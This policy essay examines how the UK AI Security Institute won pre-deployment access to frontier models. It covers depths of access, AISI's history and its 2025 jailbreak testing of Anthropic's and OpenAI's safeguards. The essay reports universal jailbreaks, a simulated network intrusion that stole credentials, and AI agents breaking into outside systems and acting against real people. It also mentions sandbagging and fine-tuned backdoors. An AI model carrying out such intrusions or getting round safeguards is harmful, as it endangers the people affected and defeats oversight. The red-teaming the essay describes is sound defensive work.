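# Technical credibility as a basis for access to frontier AI models: the UK AI Security Institute and the EU

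## What access to an unreleased model is, and what can secure it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Mythos. These models write text and code on request, and the newest can work with software tools for many hours without human direction. The skills used to repair a program can also be used to break into one, and several governments have set up bodies that examine frontier models themselves instead of relying on the developers' claims. Much of that work depends on pre-deployment access, which is permission for an outside body to test a model before the company releases it.

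The UK's testing body is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has since been renamed. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, it is industry's main contact in the US government for testing commercial systems. In the EU, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the 2024 AI Act. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has an interest in frontier models because it helps member states defend their networks.

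AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on the developers' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Britain's market is also far smaller than the EU's, but companies have still let AISI test their models.

### What a government tester does, and when

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes several kinds. Capability tests measure whether a model could help with, say, a cyber attack or a chemical weapon. Propensity tests look for conduct the developer did not intend, such as deception or sabotage. Safeguard tests check, by attacking them, whether the refusal training and filters that a company adds against misuse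 can be bypassed. Human uplift studies measure how much a model helps a person with a harmful task.

In one capability test from late 2026, AISI had models attack a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which it had built with help from the US security firm SpecterOps without planting a route in. Each model started on a separate machine with no passwords for the network. Its goal was to recover the credentials of the administrator account that controls the research department's Windows systems, and AISI gave it no further guidance. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra reached the goal in every run they completed, GPT-6.2 Astra in a median of 15.4 hours and at a cost of $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI ran the models with their safeguards off, since refusals would have hidden the ability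 under test. It cautioned that no human defenders watched the network and that a router fault gave the models a better starting position than it had intended. The result is therefore evidence of ability under favourable conditions and doesn't show how often such an attack would succeed against a defended company.

AISI could run much the same test after a model's release, but the result would be less useful. Before release, a company can still retrain the model to refuse harmful requests, tighten a filter, restrict the list of customers or hold the model back, and the public cannot yet use any weakness the tester has found. After release, anyone with an account can look for the same weakness while the company fixes it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also describes technical disadvantages of testing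 only the commercial product: its safeguards mask what the model could do without them, and request limits may leave too few runs for statistically sound results.

One weakness of early testing is that developers usually give testers a checkpoint, a version saved during development, and may keep changing the model afterwards, so the released version can differ from the one tested. Testing shortly before release can also be too late. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) identifies some risks that arise while a company is still developing the model, and a test in the last week before launch comes too late for those.

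### Depths of access

Access to a model can range from a login to a desk in the developer's office. Charnock and colleagues break it down into access to the model, information about the model, and time. Hurel and colleagues rate the security risks of each kind of access as low, medium or high. They describe these ratings as indicative and base them largely on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the project. The project did not cover testing by government regulators, so the ratings apply to a body like AISI only by analogy.

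Black-box access means that a tester can send a model requests and read its answers but cannot see its internal workings. Customers have a weak form of this access, and a company can give testers a much stronger one by adding early checkpoints, the ability to turn off filters, a "helpful-only" version not trained to refuse, and the raw chain of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers). With these, testers can find dangerous abilities and estimate how much protection the safeguards add. The chain of thought also helps testers distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that declines to.

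Black-box testing can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts at one wording of one request to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Charnock and colleagues add that black-box methods have proved unreliable for detecting backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. Hurel and colleagues rate the security risk that a tester's queries reveal ways around the safeguards as high, and the risk of theft by distillation, in which someone trains a copy on the model's answers, as medium. A helpful-only version is a further hazard because a dishonest tester could misuse it.

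Grey-box access gives a tester partial access to a model's workings. The tester may see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each piece of text, and can often use them to find the probability of a rare answer without waiting for the model to produce it. The tester may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples the tester chooses, and so bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses. But log-probabilities can also reveal a model's size and architecture. The two papers differ on the risk of fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues think that grey-box access is unlikely to pose significant security risks and that companies could provide it today. Hurel and colleagues class fine-tuning as write access to the model's internals, which they rate as the riskiest kind of access, because someone could strip out safety training or insert a backdoor.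 The risk depends largely on where the fine-tuned copy is kept. If it stays on the developer's servers and the developer deletes it after the test, a backdoor in it reaches no customer. Hurel and colleagues also recommend fine-tuning in a sealed environment.

White-box access lets a tester see and change a model's internal states as it computes. This exposes dangerous abilities that questioning misses, and may reveal sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance in a test. The evidence comes from models whose weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) anyone can download. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of theft with white-box access as high, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. The developer can allow white-box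 work without handing over the weights by keeping them on its own servers and having the tester work through a controlled connection or on its premises.

Documents matter too, and a company may guard them more closely than the model. A tester who knows the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its model, can tell whether the model failed to answer because it was unable to or because it was instructed not to. The company's own test results show what it has and hasn't tested. They also list known weaknesses, which would help an attacker, and details of the training data would give a competitor much of what it needs to build a similar model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to see governance records and interview staff as well, because a tester who has only the model must take the company's word for everything around it.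 In the most thorough audit they describe, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but they consider this out of reach for now.

The deepest access arrangement to become public came in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI agreed to give four private evaluators (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) access to checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, as each assessment requires, and to let them talk to the researchers responsible. OpenAI made the agreement under political pressure, after its AI agents had broken into outside systems that summer.

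Charnock and colleagues, writing with the EU in mind, sort access into three levels: black-box access with minimal information (AL1), grey-box access with substantial information (AL2) and white-box access with comprehensive information (AL3). Companies sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show how they meet the AI Act. The Code commits them to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues read AL1 as the minimum the Code requires, though they admit that the text is open to interpretation. Hurel and colleagues use the same three levels but put the raw chain of thought and system prompts at AL2 rather than AL1. An announcement that a tester has "AL1 access" would therefore not show whether the tester can read the model's raw chain of thought.

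Time limits what testers can do at any depth of access. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Britain obtained access without a law, but in one case in 2025, AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, evaluators can run existing tests and catch obvious faults, but they can seldom design new tests or repeat the ones that failed.

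### Four grounds of access

Giving a tester access takes up the developer's staff time, may delay a launch and puts secrets at risk. There are four main reasons why a company might give access, or be unable to.

Technical credibility is a testing body's reputation, among the companies it tests, for competent, secure and useful work. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026, although no law required OpenAI to allow it. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, credited "trusted relationships" with developers for access of this kind. Security is an important part of credibility. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute had to pause its riskiest cyber tests after AI agents in one of them acted against real people.

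Market leverage is the power to obtain something from a company because it wants to sell in your market. The companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice promised to give independent evaluators access to their models, which a company without European customers would have little reason to do. Because the AI Act backs the Code, the influence of the market is hard to separate from that of the law in this example.

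A legal power of access is a right to require a company to let others examine its model. Article 92 of the AI Act gives the Commission this right over general-purpose models.

Home-state control is the power of the government where a developer is based to decide who abroad may use or test its models. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. Home-state control differs from the other grounds for access because it can cancel them. Even if a company trusts a foreign tester, or owes it access under foreign law, the company's home government may object.

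### The claim and its rival

The argument that credibility secures access starts from the developer's interests. A company fears leaks and wasted engineering time, and it wants to learn of a dangerous flaw before an attacker finds it. A first-rate testing team eases those fears and can help find such flaws, while a large market does neither. The threat of losing customers may make a company do the minimum that a rule requires, but the company is unlikely to give its helpful-only model to people it thinks careless or incompetent. On this view, a good enough team can get access that a large market cannot secure. The main example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic let AISI test in April 2026 while EU bodies went without. An opinion piece for CEPA, a Washington think tank, attributes the companies' trust in AISI to its recruitment from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories. If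 that is right, an EU body could earn the same access by hiring well.

The same article also contains evidence for the rival explanation, which is that access follows political alignment and the consent of the developer's government. In it, Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up AISI, describes the institute's partnership with the US government as "very robust", which the article attributes to Britain's place in the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing group of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. He lists early political will and funding beside talent as reasons for the institute's success, so even a friendly account does not rest on the team alone. The interruption of September 2026 is hard to explain by credibility, because the team was as good during those 17 days as before them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*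 quotes a senior American official's explanation of the request, "Because they're American companies". Access returned when the American position changed. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to call the new arrangement permanent and said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". If the rival explanation is right, better testers would do little for an EU body that lacked Washington's consent.

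The interruption shows that the American government can stop a test, but it does not explain why a company would want a foreign tester. Political alignment with the United States cannot be the whole reason. Canada and Australia also belong to the Five Eyes and were founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes, yet CEPA describes AISI as the only non-American body to which Anthropic gave Mythos for a safety assessment. This comparison does not count for much, however, without knowing whether the Canadians and Australians asked for access and whether they had a team that could have done the work.

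## How Britain built its institute and got its first models, 2023 to 2024

Britain had almost no testing team when the companies first promised it access. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, with an initial £100 million. Nitarshan Rajkumar paused his PhD that month to join the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. When the technology investor Ian Hogarth arrived in June to chair the taskforce, Rajkumar, who had three years' experience in the field, was still the only frontier AI researcher in a department of roughly 1,500 civil servants. These details come from Hogarth's first progress report, quoted in *[Linkpost] Frontier AI Taskforce*, a LessWrong post.

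The promise dates from May 2023. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at 10 Downing Street, invited them to an AI safety summit planned for November, and persuaded each of them to let the taskforce test new models before release. TIME reports that no other country had reached such an agreement. Sunak announced the promise on 12 June in *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), saying that the three companies would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes".

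The two sides had negotiated that wording without settling the technical details. It could have meant a copy of the model's weights on government computers secure enough for classified questions, or a connection to a model on the company's own computers, where its staff might watch the tests. British officials first asked for the weights, and the companies refused. The companies had spent millions of dollars protecting the weights from theft, and if they gave them to one government, others would ask for the same. The officials then realised they could run their planned tests through a chat interface. They dropped the request and conceded in private that it had been a mistake.

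The taskforce seems to have read more into the promise than the companies meant. In September 2023 it still wrote in its first progress report that the companies had "already committed to giving us deep model access". The extract in *[Linkpost] Frontier AI Taskforce* also mentions plans for fine-tuning and for interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model as it computes), neither of which is possible through a chat interface.

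The worry remained that a company might watch the tests and then adjust its model to pass them. TIME reports that, as a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the institute's tests and not to ask individual testers to identify themselves. The testers agreed to put no classified information into the models, and asked about harmless substitutes instead. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, explained that a model that can give detailed advice on experiments with a harmless virus can do the same for a dangerous one. This method depends on how closely the substitute resembles the dangerous subject, and the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* acknowledges that testers have to check the resemblance with specialists in each field.

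This settlement complicates the argument that companies give model access to testers whose skill they respect. Companies tolerated access in large part because Britain asked for less. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers and receives no state secrets runs fairly little risk, even if the testers are mediocre.

### Money, recruits and tools

The government modelled the taskforce on the one that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. In *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the UK government promised it the same "agility and delegated authority", meaning that it could take decisions that would otherwise go up through the department. Hogarth reported directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. He knew the industry as an early investor in Anthropic. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking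 in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, he sold that stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest.

Pay was the main obstacle to hiring. Even with its special status, the taskforce could not match the AI labs. It wrote in its second progress report, quoted by Computer Weekly, "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission." It could offer direct influence on ministers and unusual work, since no other G7 government had a team able to test frontier models. The pay gap remained in May 2026, when staff below the senior leadership could earn up to £145,000 a year and, The Star reports, many of them had turned down packages worth millions at AI companies.

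It worked well enough to bring in people the companies already knew. Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance team, joined in October 2023 and became chief technology officer in May 2024. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced her arrival and that of Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in the social harms of AI. Irving and Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The advisory board included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the deputy national security adviser, so the institute could draw on intelligence staff for tests related to weapons.

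Hogarth at first measured progress by the research team's combined years of frontier AI experience. The total passed 50 years in September 2023, and Hogarth (2023) put it at 150 by 30 October. This measure is generous because a few senior hires can raise it a lot, so headcounts are more useful. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, had 23 technical researchers and hoped for 50 to 60 by the end of the year. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) put the number at just over 30 in May.

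The current figures are much larger. The AI Security Institute's own page lists funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, besides its policy and operations teams. These numbers may be slightly old, because the page names Adam Beaumont as interim director and Henry de Zoete has since become director. The Star reports "roughly 100 employees" in all and government backing of £360 million, presumably a total over several years. The institute's American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. At the article's exchange rate, £66 million is about $88 million, nearly nine times as much.

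Much of the team's early effort went into software. The institute wrote Inspect, a library for building and running evaluations, for its own use and released it as open source in May 2024. A tester defines a task, and Inspect gives it to the model, over several turns if necessary, and scores the result. Inspect can also connect the model to tools so that it works as an agent. In some tasks, known as "capture the flag", the model must find a string of text hidden in a target computer, and a program can check the answer immediately. For open questions, a second language model marks the answers against a rubric written by a subject expert, and the institute calibrates those marks against human ones. Businesses and other governments have adopted Inspect, which helps the institute's standing because a developer that already uses the tool can understand and rerun much of what British testers do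 with it.

Computing power probably mattered less in getting access to models than the official papers suggest. The institute has priority use of the national AI Research Resource, which includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. Such machines help with research on models whose weights anyone can download. But the closed models the institute examined before release ran on their developers' servers, where a government supercomputer makes little difference.

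In May 2024 the institute also announced an office in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. It wanted to recruit there and to work closely with the American government.

### The summit promise and the founding of the institute

By the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, the taskforce had a team but had not yet published a test of an unreleased model. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), records that nine developers agreed at the summit to work with governments on testing models before deployment for the most extreme risks. They included Amazon Web Services, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, xAI and the three companies that had made the promise in May. Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit*, noted that there were few details about the access. Separately,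 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on AI safety.

The government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute during the summit. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) offered to repeat the taskforce's 2024–25 budget every year until the end of the decade if the institute could show it still needed the money. The paper was more cautious about access than Sunak had been. The companies had pledged to give the taskforce access, and the government would "seek" the same for the institute.

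The paper also set limits that made it easier for companies to give the institute access. The institute would not be a regulator, would not declare any system safe and would have no responsibility for release decisions. A company could therefore let it test a model without giving it a veto over the launch. The worst likely outcome for the company was an awkward finding, and the institute has often kept its findings private, citing security and intellectual property.

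### The complaints of spring 2024

In February 2024 the institute reported that it had begun testing advanced models before their deployment, but it did not name them. The Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, did not name any either when MPs asked her in the Commons on 17 April. Two days later Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had let the institute test an unreleased model, a version of Gemini, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had yet to do so. The Commons committee repeated the story in its report at the end of May, called the reported difficulties "a major concern" if true, and asked the government to name any developer that had refused and to give the company's reasons.

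The institute's own statements support Politico's count. Its May 2024 progress report mentions "real engagement from the leading companies" but reports testing only one frontier model before deployment. The Chancellor had announced that test in that year's Budget. The model was most likely Gemini Ultra. Three people later told TIME that the institute had tested it before release, and two of them said the test had found no significant risks that were not already known.

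A year after the Downing Street meeting, only one of the three companies, Google DeepMind, had demonstrably kept the promise it made there. Although American-owned, it is based in London, and Sunak had praised it in his speech as a British success, so it had more reason than OpenAI or Anthropic to oblige a British government.

In the meantime the institute practised on models that were already public, which it could test without anyone's permission. In April 2024 it ran tests on cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous behaviour, and it published the headline results the next month. Even basic jailbreaks, prompts worded to get round a model's refusal training, defeated the safeguards. The tests also let the companies see a sample of the institute's work before OpenAI or Anthropic had, as far as the public record shows, given it an unreleased model.

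The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, doubted that more access would solve the problem. *Safety first?*, which it published just before the Seoul summit of May 2024, argued that the British approach was failing to give proper assurance that AI systems were safe, and that the settings in which people use them needed more attention.

### The first tests of Claude and o1

By the end of 2024 the institute had tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, as both companies stated in their launch documents. TIME reported in January 2025 that the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before their public launch.

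Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 that their institutes would work together on testing. In late 2024 the institutes published joint tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of o1. TIME reports that Claude did better on software engineering tasks that could help speed up AI research than any model the institutes had tested before, and that the testers could "routinely" get round its safeguards by jailbreaking.

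The first finding only compares Claude with the models the institutes had tried until then, so it does not establish that Claude could carry out AI research unaided. The second is firmer, since a single working jailbreak is enough to show that a safeguard can fail. It is harder to say whether Anthropic changed anything as a result. The institute often did not publish how companies had responded to its findings, which the Commons committee had asked the government to disclose.

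The institute planned three tiers of testing, set out in *Early lessons*, to fit its work in before a company's launch date. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a written report. If the results are worrying, specialists spend another week or two devising attacks and reading individual transcripts. The third tier uses full teams of experts, and sometimes human uplift studies, and can take several weeks. The institute described these tiers as an ideal it was still working towards. It did not know how far a clean result in the first tier could replace the other two, and a false negative there would mean the model was not tested further.

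Irving told TIME that the science behind the tests was still too weak for anyone to rule out every danger with confidence. He thought that more confidence would take far more resources, and that with the access the institute then had, only the laboratories could do some of the experiments. At the time, the institute lacked the infrastructure and expertise to examine a model's weights. Irving said it would ask for the weights again, "more intensely", if it ever needed them.

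### Whether the team or the access came first

The three companies promised access months before Britain had a team to test their models. At the time of the Downing Street meeting in May, the department had one frontier AI researcher, and testing was not yet the taskforce's declared purpose. A statement to the UK Parliament from September 2023 describes the £100 million as money to help Britain adopt safe AI. The government renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce only that month, to acknowledge its role in evaluating risk. The companies were therefore responding to a prime minister who had money to spend, wanted them at a summit and spoke of AI's risks in terms close to their own, rather than to the quality of a testing team.

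Actual access, by contrast, came after the institute had built a team. It announced its first pre-deployment tests only when it had about two dozen researchers, and it could hardly have run them with fewer. But a team wasn't enough to secure access. By April 2024 the institute had more than 20 researchers, led by senior hires from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, yet Politico reported that it had still not received any unreleased models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta.

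Several things changed between that report and the end of the year, and their effects are hard to separate. The institute grew and published its first results and its testing software. In May, 16 developers made new commitments on severe risks in Seoul, though these concerned their own safety practices and openness to governments more than access for testers. The Labour Party won the summer's general election after promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", which gave those companies a reason to show that voluntary testing worked. In August, the American institute signed its own agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to models before deployment.

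The American agreements weaken the case that Britain got access to models because of the quality of its team. The American institute had about a tenth of the money, and TIME describes its offices in Maryland and Colorado as mouldy, but it obtained formal agreements from two of the companies that had reportedly kept Britain waiting. A company's home government evidently doesn't need the best testers to get an agreement. The comparison is weaker evidence about foreign governments, which don't have a home government's hold over the company. For them, a good team may matter more.

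The summit extended the promise from three companies to nine and attached it to a public event, which gave MPs a commitment to measure the companies against six months later. It provided no means of enforcing the promise, and the terms did not favour Britain, since the developers had agreed to work with governments in general. Gill's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* lists the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, among those who attended. Other governments had heard the same promise, but Britain already had staff who could take it up.

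The companies also went on sharing models with the new government after Sunak, who had asked for access, lost office in the summer of 2024, even though the law that Labour had promised did not appear. In October 2025 the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that the institute had tested more than 30 models since its founding and that the arrangement was still voluntary. Sunak's personal standing with three executives can't explain why access continued after he left. The companies evidently found the arrangement worth continuing, and in 2025 two of them had the institute attack their safeguards and help repair them.

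## Testing safeguards with Anthropic and OpenAI, 2025

NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, from December 2024, describes a single joint British and American test of one model around its launch. In 2025, although no law required it, Anthropic and OpenAI let AISI test their safeguards over a longer period. AISI's testers attacked the safeguards, reported what they found, and attacked again after the companies had made repairs. At OpenAI this went on for months.

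Most of the public evidence appeared on 12 September 2025, when Anthropic published *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* and OpenAI published *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI*. AISI welcomed both in a short statement, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. All three had reasons to describe the work favourably, since the companies were advertising the safety of their products and AISI depended on their goodwill. AISI's staff have signed strict non-disclosure agreements, according to *AI oversight*, a September 2026 opinion piece in Mint, so a dissenting account from a tester is unlikely. The companies' accounts are still specific enough to show what they and the testers exchanged.

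### What the companies handed over

Besides training a model to refuse harmful requests, a company usually runs classifiers, separate programs that screen users' messages and the model's answers. OpenAI also runs monitors, language models that reason about whether an exchange breaks its rules, and it bans accounts that break them. AISI's main aim at OpenAI was to find universal jailbreaks, attacks that work for a wide range of harmful requests, before anyone else did.

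AISI and CAISI tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks. AISI also worked on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased safeguards | Several early versions of the classifiers, then newer ones as Anthropic improved them | Prototypes of the safeguard systems |
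| Versions of the model | A range from completely unprotected to fully protected, including helpful-only versions | Helpful-only versions with certain guardrails removed |
| Internal documents | Safeguard design, known vulnerabilities, safeguards reports, lists of prohibited requests | Safeguard design, policy guidance on biological misuse |
| Data from the safeguards at work | The classifiers' scores | The monitors' chain of thought |
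| Protections switched off for testing | Varied with the version supplied | Selected filters and the system that bans accounts |

Each of these saves testers time or makes results easier to interpret. Testers who can see a classifier's score know how close an attempt came to getting through, while an ordinary user learns only that it failed. With the banning system off, testers could keep working after attempts that would have got a customer banned.

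The most sensitive item shared was probably Anthropic's list of known vulnerabilities, which would be valuable to an attacker. Anthropic gave it to AISI, a foreign government body, as well as to American testers. This is good evidence that Anthropic trusted AISI to keep a secret, and better evidence than any compliment in the published accounts.

### What they got back

Anthropic says the government testers found a range of ways a determined user could get harmful exchanges past its classifiers. Some needed only a patch, while others led the company to improve how the classifiers recognise disguised harmful content. One universal jailbreak exposed a design fault, so Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address that whole class of weakness instead of blocking only that attack. When it published its account, it was still using the testers' most recent universal jailbreak to make improvements.

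The redesign is the strongest evidence that the findings were useful. A company might patch a bug to please a government, but it is much less likely to rebuild the protection around its main product unless its own engineers think the fault is serious.

The work at OpenAI began in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week. AISI would probe a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would test it again. OpenAI says it received more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from AISI in this period. Some led to engineering changes in the product, others to changes in policy enforcement, and others to further training of OpenAI's classifiers. OpenAI also used the universal jailbreaks AISI had found to measure how well its monitors worked. Tests of the whole product, as a customer would use it, found settings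 that let harmful material pass without alerting the moderation system, which OpenAI also corrected.

According to OpenAI, AISI judged that the full moderation system became substantially stronger. Towards the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and developing one triggered many warnings that would probably have led to a ban in ordinary use. OpenAI also points out that AISI had information and conditions no real attacker would have, so some of the failures it found would have been much harder for an outsider to find.

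Some of the repairs came after release. Anthropic says the testers found weaknesses both before and after deployment, and OpenAI deliberately kept its programme separate from any one launch. Neither company gives dates for individual repairs, so the public can't tell how many flaws the companies fixed before customers could have exploited them.

The US center CAISI discovered two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using. It first thought that nobody could exploit them, but after more work it built an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, the fastest documented repair. CAISI did this work on a far smaller budget than AISI's, which suggests that a small expert team can be useful to a company without funding on that scale.

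It also makes AISI's contribution harder to measure. Anthropic attributes its findings to the two institutes together. NIST, the American agency that houses CAISI, credits the improvements at both companies to CAISI's research, completed in partnership with AISI. OpenAI separates the two institutes' work more clearly, but it also had other outside partners and ran more than 5,000 hours of testing on its biological safeguards in three other campaigns. AISI's reports may have been the most useful part of that effort, but OpenAI's account doesn't establish this.

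### How often findings led to changes

Neither company says what share of the findings it acted on. OpenAI writes that "some" of AISI's reports led to each kind of repair, so some reports may have led to none. The British government's figures are even less precise. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), written when Beaumont was AISI's director, refers to "dozens of vulnerabilities" from the biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) claims that the institute's findings strengthen safeguards in real systems and help companies make deployment decisions, but gives no figures or examples. The record is thin partly because AISI had shared its results mainly within government and with the companies until December 2025, as it acknowledges in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

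AISI seems to learn what happens to its findings. Xander Davies leads the institute's red team, the staff who play the attacker. In a May 2026 New York Times article, reprinted by The Indian Express, he said of companies, "They try to fix it, report something back to us." If companies report back routinely, AISI could work out how often they act, even if it can't publish their names.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, comes closest to measuring how safeguards have changed. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart and timed how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. The earlier system took 10 minutes because a publicly known attack worked. The later one required a new attack and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

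This is one comparison between two unnamed systems, which may come from different companies, and the times depend on the attacker's skill. AISI attributes the progress to several companies adding layers of protection and working harder to find and fix universal jailbreaks. AISI's own tests were part of that work, but the report doesn't isolate their effect.

The rest of the chapter on safeguards reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Jailbroken systems gave prohibited information about as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards. Fixes had made attacks harder but not impossible. Safeguards were usually much weaker against other kinds of misuse than against biological misuse, and basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent systems.

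AISI also tested whether more capable models are harder to attack, using data from a public competition it ran with the security firm Gray Swan AI. It found almost no relationship, with differences in capability accounting for less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). AISI concluded that the strength of a safeguard depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into it.

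That conclusion makes AISI's own influence harder to judge. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute unusually deep access, perhaps because they were already spending heavily on safeguards. If so, their systems would have improved more than others' even if AISI had contributed little. The redesign at Anthropic and the fixes at OpenAI show that the institute contributed something, but how much of the 40-fold difference came from outside testing is unknown.

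The 2025 accounts do not mention any finding that delayed, narrowed or cancelled a release. They describe changes only to safeguards. This is weak evidence that no release was affected, because a company has little reason to advertise that government testers held up its product. But it is what one would expect, since the institute's founding terms gave it no say over releases.

### How access and skill feed each other

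The case for technical credibility depends on a cycle. Skilled testers produce findings a company can use, so the company comes to trust them and gives them deeper access. With that access, the testers learn how the systems work and find faults that are harder to detect. If this is right, a company would agree to testing even when it is not required to, because it gets valuable work in return, and the arrangement would become more valuable each year.

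The step from skill to useful findings is the best documented. OpenAI credits a team that combined experts in attacking AI systems with biosecurity specialists, and says that AISI used its understanding of the system's design to create attacks. Anthropic emphasises governments' knowledge of cyber security, intelligence analysis and how attackers are likely to behave, which a private testing firm would find harder to supply. But access also helped, because even a moderately good team would have found more if it could see the monitors' reasoning and did not risk a ban.

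The claim that findings earn trust is mostly an inference. Anthropic describes the people who received its internal documents as "trusted government red-teamers" but doesn't say how they earned that trust. Beaumont wrote that developers keep working with AISI because its evaluations are "rigorous, reproducible and grounded in real‑world risk", but this is a director's opinion of his own institute. In *Reflections on AISI*, a 2026 post, Geoffrey Irving, the institute's departing chief scientist, saw something "self-reinforcing about success" there, because when the institute used its unusual freedom to get results, people tended to give it more. He was describing its relations with the rest of the British government, so his remark is not evidence that companies behave the same way, though they may.

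There is direct evidence that good results brought more access within a single project. OpenAI used AISI's earlier results to build special configurations that let the institute test better. AISI's work with Anthropic began with consultations and grew into repeated access at several stages of development. This sequence fits the theory that good results lead to more access, but there is another possible explanation. Over the same period, the British government signed broader memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere, all of which included commitments to work with AISI. A company that wanted good relations with the government might have deepened its cooperation with AISI for that reason too.

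Anthropic also says that sustained collaboration lets outside teams learn a system in depth and find more complex weaknesses, which supports the last step, that access builds skill. Anthropic's staff were in daily contact with the testers during critical phases. This shows that AISI became better at testing Anthropic's defences, but it is less certain that the skill applies to other companies. Methods and software probably carry over, but confidentiality must limit how much testers can use their knowledge of one company's design when they examine another's.

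Self-interest could explain why the companies cooperated. British taxpayers paid the testers, so the companies mainly had to provide engineers' time and accept the risk of a leak. In return, they received expert criticism and could tell customers that two governments had tested their products for weaknesses and helped fix them. OpenAI lists increased adoption of AI among the benefits of the work.

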